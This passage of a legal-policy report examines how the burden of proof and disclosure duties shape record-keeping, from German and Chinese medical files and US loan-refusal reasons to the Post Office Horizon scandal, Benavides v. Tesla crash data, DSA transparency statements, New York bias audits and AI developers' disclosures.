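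The change greatly altered hospitals' incentives to keep detailed records. Between 2002 and 2010, a hospital had to disprove fault with whatever evidence it had, so it could lose a case because of a missing note. Since 2010, hiding a note has been risky, and a hospital has been safer not writing it at all. The patient can argue that a missing note itself breaks the regulations on medical records, which would bring back the presumption of fault. Otherwise, she has to prove the doctors' carelessness from a file that doesn't describe it.

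### German patient records

German law deals with missing records more directly. Section 630f of the Civil Code requires doctors to promptly record the measures and results that matter for current and future treatment, and to keep the file for ten years after treatment ends. If a medically required, essential measure is missing from the file, or the doctor has not kept the file, the court presumes under section 630h(3) that the doctor never took the measure.

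Suppose the chest-pain patient says that her German hospital never did an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and her file contains none. The court presumes that none was done. The hospital can rebut this with a printout from the machine or testimony from the nurse who attached the electrodes. If it cannot, the omission is proved, but the patient normally still has to prove that it was a mistake and that it harmed her. This presumption is much narrower than the Chinese reversal because it settles only whether the ECG was done.

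| What happened to the record | China today | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded a required examination | Possible presumption of fault, if this breaks the rules on medical records | Court presumes that the examination did not happen |
| The hospital lost the file | Court presumes fault | Court presumes that the required measures did not happen, if the hospital still had to keep the file |
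| Someone altered the file and hid the change | Court presumes fault | The entry loses its special weight as evidence |

German courts also limit the incentive to pad medical records. They have long held that doctors have no legal duty to record something unless there is a medical reason to do so. Adding standard phrases about how carefully the nurse listened therefore helps the hospital very little. This is a useful model for AI logs, because a developer would benefit from recording what its engineers need to reconstruct a rating, but not from adding general assurances.

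In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to software. A patient had gone to an eye doctor about dark spots in his vision and later suffered a detached retina. The doctor relied on an electronic entry about the examination, but the software did not show whether anyone had changed entries afterwards. The court held that such an entry does not carry the special weight that courts normally give to a prompt and complete medical record. A judge can still consider it along with the other evidence. The decision gives doctors a reason to buy software that keeps the original entry and every change, and developers a reason to sell it.

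It is much harder to establish whether German doctors write better notes because of section 630h(3). The section came into force in February 2013, but it largely wrote down what the courts had been doing for decades, so doctors who followed legal advice would already have adjusted. Hospitals were also moving from paper to electronic records, which made it easier to fill in every field and to copy yesterday's text into today's entry. Longer files after 2013 would therefore be weak evidence that the presumption worked, or that the notes had become more informative.

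### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally have to keep a consumer's application and the statement of reasons for 25 months.

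A lender's duty to give reasons for refusing a loan doesn't move the burden of proof. The difference matters for incentives because a reversed burden costs a lender nothing until somebody sues, whereas the duty applies to every refusal, including the many that nobody will challenge. A lender therefore needs a model that can produce reasons cheaply and in large numbers.

With an old-fashioned scorecard, which awards points for each fact about the applicant, this is straightforward. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and an applicant scores 60:

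| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall by each method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 40 | 5 or 20 |
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 42 | 15 or 12 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 or 5 |

The first method gives payment history as the main reason, and the second gives income. Both accurately describe the same refusal by the same completely readable model. The lender also doesn't have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough. The applicant learns from the letter which facts mattered, but not how much they mattered or what would have changed the result.

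Complex models make the calculation harder, because the effect of income might depend on everything else in the application. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the rule for many lenders, said that this difficulty does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the reasons must be precise even if the model is too opaque for the lender itself to identify them. In practice, such a lender could not lawfully use that model to refuse people. In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the CFPB said that a lender using a complex model may not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if it wasn't the real reason.

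The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This did not change the statute or the regulation, so lenders still had to tell applicants why they were refused. That duty also remained after the changes to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the three main changes abolish liability based only on unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict credit programmes aimed at particular groups. The changes give lenders less legal reason to check whether their models refuse one group more often than another.

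There is some direct evidence that the duty influenced how firms build models. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network for credit scoring that could produce the reasons lenders have to give. Its engineers constrained the network so that increasing any given input could move the score in only one direction. More missed payments, for example, can never raise an applicant's score. For each factor, the lender can then calculate how much the score would rise if the applicant had the best possible value, and report the factors with the largest differences. Equifax presented the ability to produce these reasons as a main selling point, which makes the link to the rule unusually clear.

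Lenders can still use complex models under the duty to give reasons. Upstart, an online lender, uses machine learning with a very large number of variables under the same law. A lender can comply by constraining the model, or by leaving it unchanged and adding a tool that generates reasons afterwards. The second option is more worrying because a reason that sounds right is easy to produce.

Researchers at Stanford University and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, tested such tools in 2022. They applied products from seven companies, along with open-source tools, to credit models of varying complexity. Some tools could reliably identify features that mattered to a refusal. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended a good deal on how carefully people chose and used the tools. The duty to give reasons had therefore helped create a market for tools that can work. But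 the law does not make a lender buy a good one, and the applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the lender did.

Even lenders' decades-long preference for readable scorecards may not have been a response to the duty. Scorecards were cheap, familiar to staff and accurate enough, and bank supervisors separately expected banks to understand and test their models. The obvious comparison would be with lenders in a country that had similar supervision and data but not the duty.

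### Computer evidence in England

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once kept a computer-produced document out of an English criminal trial unless the prosecution could show that nobody had misused the computer in a way that made the document inaccurate. The prosecution also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

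The courts required little evidence that a computer had been working properly. A signed certificate could be enough. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, although the detective knew only how the tills operated and could not examine their software. Parliament had put the burden on the party with access to the computer, but prosecutors had found an easy way to meet it while disclosing very little to the defendant.

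The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section served no useful purpose. Part of its reasoning was sound. Anyone who relied on a printout from someone else's computer, such as a bank's, had trouble certifying how it worked, and a faulty machine could still pass if nobody had noticed the fault. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Computer Weekly has reported that the Post Office, which had carried the burden when it brought its own prosecutions, supported the change. The Chinese hospitals also helped to remove a burden they had carried.

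The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that civil law is slightly different. Parliament repealed the equivalent section for civil cases in 1995, and no presumption replaced it. If that is right, an injured patient suing in an English civil court would not have to overcome the presumption, though she would still have to prove her claim.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, at about the time of the repeal. When Horizon reported that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office itself brought 736 prosecutions, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, and other prosecutors brought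 the rest.

In theory, subpostmasters could rebut the presumption by producing evidence that Horizon was faulty. This hardly ever worked because, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains, they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find a fault. They also lacked the records. Fujitsu's engineers logged known errors and opened a ticket for each problem they investigated, so the evidence existed almost from the beginning, but it took nearly twenty years to reach the people who needed it.

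| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The repeal of section 69 takes effect while the Post Office is installing Horizon |
| Autumn 2010 | Fujitsu describes a bug in an internal note; weeks later, a jury convicts the subpostmaster Seema Misra of theft without hearing about it |
| July 2013 | Independent investigators report that the Post Office has acknowledged defects affecting 76 branches |
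| 2018 | The error log and the tickets reach the claimants' experts in a civil lawsuit by 555 people |
| October 2019 | The Post Office discloses about 5,000 more documents from the log after the trial has ended |
| December 2019 | The High Court finds that Horizon's bugs could, and sometimes did, create false shortfalls |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions, including Misra's |

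Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. In 2026, a minister told a House of Commons committee that officials had identified 1,002 people covered by the law as of October 2025.

Horizon is a strong example of what can happen when the party without the records has to find the fault, but it is less clear how many convictions the repeal caused. DIGIT reported that the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which would have been wrong under either rule. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the computer evidence against them. Even if section 69 had still been in force, the Post Office could probably have found somebody to sign a certificate or testify that Horizon was working.

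Still, a certificate might have helped a little. Someone would have had to state that the system had operated properly at a particular branch during particular weeks, and the defence could have asked what that statement was based on. An engineer who knew about the error log would have found that question uncomfortable. Under the presumption, the prosecution did not have to address whether the system had worked properly until the defendant had found some evidence of a fault.

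The presumption weakened the prosecution's reason to examine Horizon's records, but it does not seem to have made the system less capable of recording its own behaviour. Besides the error log, Horizon kept an archive of transactions from which an expert could have reconstructed much of what happened in a branch. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu covered only a limited number of requests for archived data each year, and the Post Office could often win without making one. This failure differs from the one in the economic models, where a developer without a burden of proof keeps no log. Fujitsu needed an error log to run the system, but the law let the prosecution proceed as if the log contained nothing relevant.

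### Reforming the English presumption

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked the public whether to change the presumption. PROBabLE Futures, a university research project on AI in criminal justice, urged the ministry to make developers and prosecutors prove that their systems are reliable. Ministers have long objected that almost every prosecution involves some computer evidence, so a duty to prove that every phone and till was working would delay trials. The consultation therefore asked whether to treat an ordinary text message differently from output that software has calculated. Calculated output would include Horizon's account balances and a rating produced by an AI system.

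Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that on 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption and admit contested computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, relayed the government's own comparison with other countries. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered. Germany requires formal tests of systems, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot said that these countries' courts have not ground to a halt.

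Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister, Baroness Levitt, wanted to make the change through the rules of criminal procedure instead of a statute. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on that basis. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron welcomed the minister's engagement but called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would challenge a system they cannot get access to. The subpostmasters faced the same problem, and changing the presumption solves only part of it. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system is reliable must produce some evidence, but the defendant still needs enough access to judge whether that evidence is sound.

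The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's latest published step is small. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts concern cases where one system produces both hearsay and direct evidence. A Horizon printout contained both, since it combined figures that a clerk had typed with balances that the software had calculated. In some circumstances, the law already requires proof of what people enter, and the drafts are meant to make prosecutors comply with that requirement.

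The next set of rules, which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee signed in June, did not include these drafts and left the part on hearsay unchanged. Most of those rules took effect on 5 October. The Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) do not discuss computer evidence either. So the government has chosen to make prosecutors apply the existing law more carefully, and the presumption that helped convict the subpostmasters remains in place.

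### Crash recorders

In the car industry, good records became common without any shift in the burden of proof. Car makers began saving a few seconds of data around a crash to check whether their airbags had fired correctly. The airbag control module already measured how quickly the car was slowing down, so saving the data cost little.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued a rule on event data recorders in cars in 2006. The rule left installation voluntary but specified which data a recorder must capture, including speed, braking and seat belt use, and in what format. It also required car makers to ensure that a tool for reading the data was commercially available. By 2012 the agency estimated that about 96% of new cars and light trucks would have a recorder. It proposed making recorders compulsory, then dropped the proposal in 2019 because nearly all new vehicles already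 had one.

This is the clearest measured change of the four, but the burden of proof can explain little of it, because that burden stayed with injured people throughout. The legal rule probably mattered more for access to the recorders' data. A car can have an excellent recorder that only its manufacturer can read. In 2010, when Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated on their own, the Associated Press reported that the company had only one laptop in the United States that could read its recorders.

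Car makers also had more to gain from recorders than a developer with defective software would. When American investigators read the recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration, 35 showed no braking, which suggested that those drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. A firm that expects most of its records to clear it will keep them even when the other side has to prove the case, but a developer that would never lose a lawsuit if it kept no logs doesn't have that reason to keep them.

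The European Union has gone further and made recorders compulsory, for new car models from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024. But the EU wants them mainly for road safety research. The data must be anonymous, and the regulation lets national authorities use it to study accidents. An injured person who wants the data for a lawsuit has to rely on other law.

The standard recorder was also designed around a human driver, so in a case about AI it can show whether the driver braked but not whether the software detected a pedestrian. Germany addressed part of this problem in 2017 by requiring cars with highly automated driving functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system. This record helps to establish who was driving, but doesn't explain why the system drove as it did.

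### *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American case shows how much can depend on data that no standard recorder contains. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at over 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

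Angulo and the Benavides family carried the burden of proof when they sued Tesla, so what Autopilot had recorded before the crash mattered a great deal. For years, their lawyers could not get this data. According to an August 2025 *Washington Post* report, Tesla said it did not have it. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who found the data on a chip from the wrecked car. The car had also sent Tesla a copy shortly after the crash, and Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla denied deliberately hiding anything and blamed clumsiness.

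The recovered data was useful because it covered the software as well as the driver. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. A basic recorder would have shown that the car was speeding and the driver was inattentive, which was how Tesla explained the crash. The additional data let the claimants ask why a system that had detected the obstacle did not stop or warn the driver in time.

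In August 2025 the jury put the claimants' losses at about $129 million and found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Electrek, which covers electric vehicles, reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct and upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026.

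Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, where the appeal was pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups object to the punitive damages and to what they see as a new duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The court could decide both points without addressing crash data.

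The case is a poor test of whether a burden of proof leads firms to keep logs. Tesla collected the data even though the claimants bore the burden, most likely because its engineers use crashes to improve the software. The case is better evidence about whether claimants can get data that a firm has already collected. Ordinary American disclosure rules gave the claimants a right to the data, and spoliation law allowed penalties for destroying it, but they got it only because the chip had survived and somebody could read it. If the chip had been destroyed in the fire or at the scrapyard, they would have needed to prove that a copy existed on a server they could not search. If Tesla had borne the burden, its lawyers would have had their own reason to search that server, at least if they expected the data to help.

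## Surveys and studies of what organisations record

Tesla collected its crash data even though the other side carried the burden of proof, most likely because its engineers wanted the data. Researchers have asked practitioners why their organisations keep records, to find out how common such motives are. Others have read what companies publish when a law requires them to explain or audit their systems.

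### What 100 practitioners reported

In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. They screened 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and invited those who qualified until 100 had responded. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. The survey asked what their organisations recorded, which records they kept to satisfy internal rules or outside authorities, and what had changed as a result.

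Automatic record-keeping was common, with 87% reporting it. Respondents could choose several reasons for keeping records:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Check that the system works, or find faults | 65% |
| Provide support | 53% |
| Check that people use the system properly | 51% |
| Monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
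| Comply with laws and regulations | 31% |

Those who mentioned the law mainly cited data protection rules, so the 31% figure is weak evidence of fear of lawsuits. Outside demands did have some effect, since 16% said that their organisation had to record information it would rather not record.

Of the 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those said the change was positive. Some mentioned better compliance or efficiency, and one wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

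But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Chappidi and colleagues list ways staff may do this, including adjusting the timing or contents of records, leaving things out, and falsifying entries, but they don't count how often each happened. One respondent had seen people change data in bulk before an audit to meet their performance targets, then change it back afterwards.

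Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for organisations rearranging their work so that they can give an account of it. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that before computers can track an activity, someone has to break it into recordable steps and get people to follow them. People then adjust their behaviour to the tracking. For example, when employers began using badge swipes to check office attendance, some employees swiped in, had a coffee and left. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. Nurses could similarly press a "reviewed" button in a triage system without doing a proper review.

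The survey is better evidence that these effects exist than of how common they are. Its respondents were online volunteers, not a random sample of organisations, and nobody checked their answers against records. A junior developer, for example, may not know why the legal department keeps certain files. The figure of 23 is also hard to interpret, because some people won't admit that their colleagues tamper with records, and "pushing back" can mean just complaining.

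### Reasons for removing a post

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that remove or restrict content to give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons and to send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. By November 2026 the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements. Like the American rule on refused loans, this requirement is a duty to give reasons and doesn't shift the burden of proof.

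*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch. Eighteen of the statements had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. Of these, 15 restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but didn't explain what in the item had broken it. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The best statement explained that the platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions it did not use.

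A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. The result also depends on what counts as a reason. Brandes accepted "Photo Quality Issue" as a reason for rejecting a photograph. If a reason must include a fact about the particular item, 24 of the 25 statements fail. The sample shows that empty explanations are easy to find, but 23 of the 25 statements came from a single day, so it gives no reliable estimate of their share of the database.

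### Correct format, useful content and truth

Brandes distinguishes four properties that people easily confuse. Suppose a nurse overrides a triage rating and the software requires a reason, so the nurse types "clinical judgement".

| Property | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The entry fits the required format | Software can check |
| Adequacy | The entry is specific enough to explain and challenge the decision | Someone has to read it |
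| Fidelity | The entry is true | Compare it with evidence from elsewhere |
| Merits | The decision was right | Judge the decision itself |

The nurse's entry conforms, but it is inadequate because it would fit any patient. It may also be untrue, if the nurse overrode the rating by accident. A useful record has to be adequate and true. If the decision it describes is wrong, the record helps someone find the mistake.

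Brandes used invented records to show how little a format check catches. In one, all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were blank, and the standard check still accepted it. In another, Brandes rewrote a reviewer's dissent as agreement. This record also passed three additional checks for blank fields and internal contradictions.

Some of Brandes's own example records were inadequate. They came from a template and contained the same instructions for challenging a decision in five unrelated fields, from data labelling to clinical trials. Nobody wrote them with a lawsuit in mind, so boilerplate alone is weak evidence that an author was guarding against one.

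### Larger studies of the same database

Studies of the database's early months found false or contradictory entries on a much larger scale. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days, from September 2023. They compared these with the platforms' own transparency reports for partly overlapping periods:

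| Platform | Its statements in the database | Its own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No use of automation | Automation in 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 46.7 million items removed automatically |
| TikTok | 95% of removals automated | 45% of removals automated |

Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Facebook's figures are consistent if "automatic" includes partly automated decisions, but X's are much harder to reconcile. X also labelled 99.8% of the content it acted on as synthetic media, a category meant for content such as AI-generated images. The database accepted all these entries because they fitted its format. Outsiders could find the problem only by comparing the entries with a second set of records, and even then they couldn't tell which set was wrong.

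In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) found that the platforms had a lot of freedom in what they wrote, and estimated that over 99.8% of statements cited a breach of the platform's own terms instead of a law. Trujillo and colleagues found that platforms rarely used the optional fields for more detail. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its statements, but it was always "other".

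Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, suggest that this vagueness is partly due to the form itself, because its categories overlap. Age restrictions, for example, appear under both the protection of minors and "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so both categories apply, and the form does not specify which to choose. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, a 2025 paper on the same database, notes that the form had no dedicated field for action against a whole account, so platforms had to record it as "other".

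Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort the published rules of 31 online services into the database's categories. The model had no legal reason to be vague, but it chose the catch-all category most often, in 21.4% of its assignments. This is weak evidence that the form itself can produce vague records, because a human reader agreed with only 12% of the catch-all choices in a small sample. The overlap in the form is better evidence. A regulator that wanted informative AI logs would have to design the fields carefully, because even honest developers can produce vague records if the form offers no better option.

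### Bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced documents about AI systems themselves. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Auditors compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. The four-fifths ratio in the federal Guidelines is based on a similar comparison, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

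For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell a violation from a case the law doesn't cover.

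Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below four-fifths. But several auditors told researchers that they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

The burden of proof may help explain this. A rejected applicant needs evidence of unequal results to bring a disparate impact claim, and an unfavourable audit would give her that evidence. The city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise employers to break the publication rule, but they have no record of such advice.

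In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of these, at least one ratio was below four-fifths. Some employers evidently publish unfavourable numbers, so selective publication cannot be the full explanation.

Many of the audits contained little information about how the tools worked in practice. At least one auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores couldn't show anything about the tool. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an employer's audit might include few or none of its own applicants. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for.

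Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If it selected all 50, the women's rate would be 95 out of 150 and the ratio about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios would be below four-fifths in the worst case, and 28% if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

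Some employers or auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. An applicant rejected in 2023 who later looked for evidence might find only the 2024 audit.

Part of the problem is that the city's rules left it largely to auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The state comptroller also called enforcement ineffective in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). New York's experience is therefore a poor guide to what a precise and well-enforced duty would achieve.

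### What AI developers publish

Model cards are the most common kind of public document about AI models. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2018 as short, standard descriptions of what a model is for, how well it works for different groups, and where it fails. In a study published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on the Hugging Face website. People usually described how they had trained the model, but they filled in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact much less often. An expert helping an injured person bring a claim would most want the sections on evaluation and limitations. Many people who upload models to Hugging Face are researchers or hobbyists with little reason to expect a lawsuit, so these gaps probably reflect lack of effort more than legal caution.

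The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the largest AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, gave 13 companies an average of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

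The drop exaggerates how much companies changed, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored several companies for the first time and made several of the criteria stricter. But some companies did stop publishing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it did not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest.

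Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much better than those that sell to consumers. Business customers may demand more documentation, which would fit the economic argument that informed buyers can get developers to improve. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored higher if they wrote their own transparency reports, so some of the differences in scores may reflect how much work companies put into the Index. A high score wouldn't necessarily help the chest-pain patient, because the Index measures what companies publish, not what they log about individual patients.

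### Lawyers and the missing report

Some evidence is never written down because lawyers advise against it. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After a data breach, an American company often has its lawyers hire the investigators so it can argue that legal privilege protects the investigators' findings from disclosure.

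Companies can't always keep their breach reports out of a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, its accountant and four regulators. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

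Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers had become so cautious that they often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who within the company could see the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. This left less evidence that could hurt the company in court, but it also gave the company's engineers less information to prevent the next breach.

A similar pattern seems likely after an accident with a triage system. The automatic log would usually remain open to disclosure, because privilege protects communications and work prepared for a lawsuit, not the underlying facts. But the engineers might explain why the system underrated the patient only in a phone call with a lawyer. Moving the burden of proof to the developer could make this better or worse, because a developer that needs a favourable explanation has a reason to commission one, but also a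 reason to hear the answer privately before anyone writes it down.

The interviews concern breaches, where lawsuits are common and the company usually doesn't have the burden of proof. They show how lawyers influence records but don't measure how many breaches end without a report. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting the investigation, whether or not a lawyer runs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. For AI, this would let engineers write frankly about an accident while the patient still received the log.

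### Symbolic compliance

The American civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination without saying exactly what employers had to do to comply. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written policies that demonstrated their commitment to the law. These structures could be merely symbolic, because an employer could have a complaints procedure and still hire and promote the same kinds of people as before.

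A 2011 study by Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of a policy or procedure as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether it worked. This is the best available evidence that the persuasive but empty report in the economic model could succeed in a real court, though the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

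AI law is at a similar stage. Terms such as "reasonable care" and "risk management" are still vague, and consultants, lawyers and standards bodies are working out what firms should have on file. If judges learn what careful AI development looks like from these files, a developer may do well in court just by having an impressive risk policy. Judges could avoid this by asking how the policy changed the system that caused the harm.

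### When formal records improve practice

A reporting requirement can change what organisations do, even if it starts as a formality. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to report their water quality to customers each year, and the larger ones have to post the report to every household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated in 2008 that this requirement cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44% and their severe health violations by 40% to 57%. The reports went to people who drank the water and contained test results that were difficult to present misleadingly.

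Evidence from employers is more mixed. A 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly used three decades of data from 708 private workplaces. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had little effect on how many women and Black people became managers. Workplaces that made a particular person or committee responsible for progress saw larger gains. Employers chose these measures themselves, so some of the difference may come from how committed they already were.

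The Transparency Index provides some direct evidence about AI companies. When it first asked companies to submit reports, for its 2024 edition, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 criteria. Several also set up internal processes for preparing such reports. The lower scores in 2025 suggest that public ranking may not be enough to keep companies disclosing, particularly when they lose little by stopping.

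These examples weaken the claim that required records are mostly for show. They also suggest that a record is more likely to improve practice if it contains measurements, reaches someone who can act on them, and someone is responsible for it.

### Telling a useful record from a defensive one

A reader of a developer's or hospital's file can look for several signs.

| More likely to be useful | More likely to be defensive |
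|---|---|
| It contains facts about this patient and this rating | The same text would fit any patient |
| The system or a staff member made it at the time | Someone wrote it after the complaint or overwrote an earlier version |
| An expert can use it to repeat the decision | It describes only policies and procedures |
| It includes failures and says how much data is missing | Every test is a pass, and nobody says how many tests there were |
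| It matches records that another organisation keeps | Nothing outside the firm can confirm it |
| Engineers or nurses use it in their own work | Only lawyers and auditors read it |

The comparison with outside records deserves the most weight because only it can expose a well-written lie. The other checks are easier to misread. Templated entries may come from a badly designed form, and a developer that expects this scrutiny can include a few harmless failures to make its file look honest.

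None of these studies isolates the effect of the burden of proof. The platforms and New York employers had to produce their documents regardless of who would carry the burden in a lawsuit, the Transparency Index is voluntary, and the employers that Edelman studied faced pressure from regulators, the public and the courts. A better study would compare similar developers, or one developer's products in different countries, before and after the burden shifted for some but not others. Experts who did not know which rule applied could then try to reconstruct individual decisions from the files, which would be much more informative than counting pages.

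## Technical tests of explanations and logs as evidence

A firm that carries the burden of proof will look for the cheapest evidence that persuades a court. The burden therefore encourages firms to build inspectable systems only if judges and experts can distinguish a faithful account of what a system did from one that merely suits the firm. Computer scientists have tested how well this can be done, and their results depend heavily on the kind of record.

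### Explanations made after the fact

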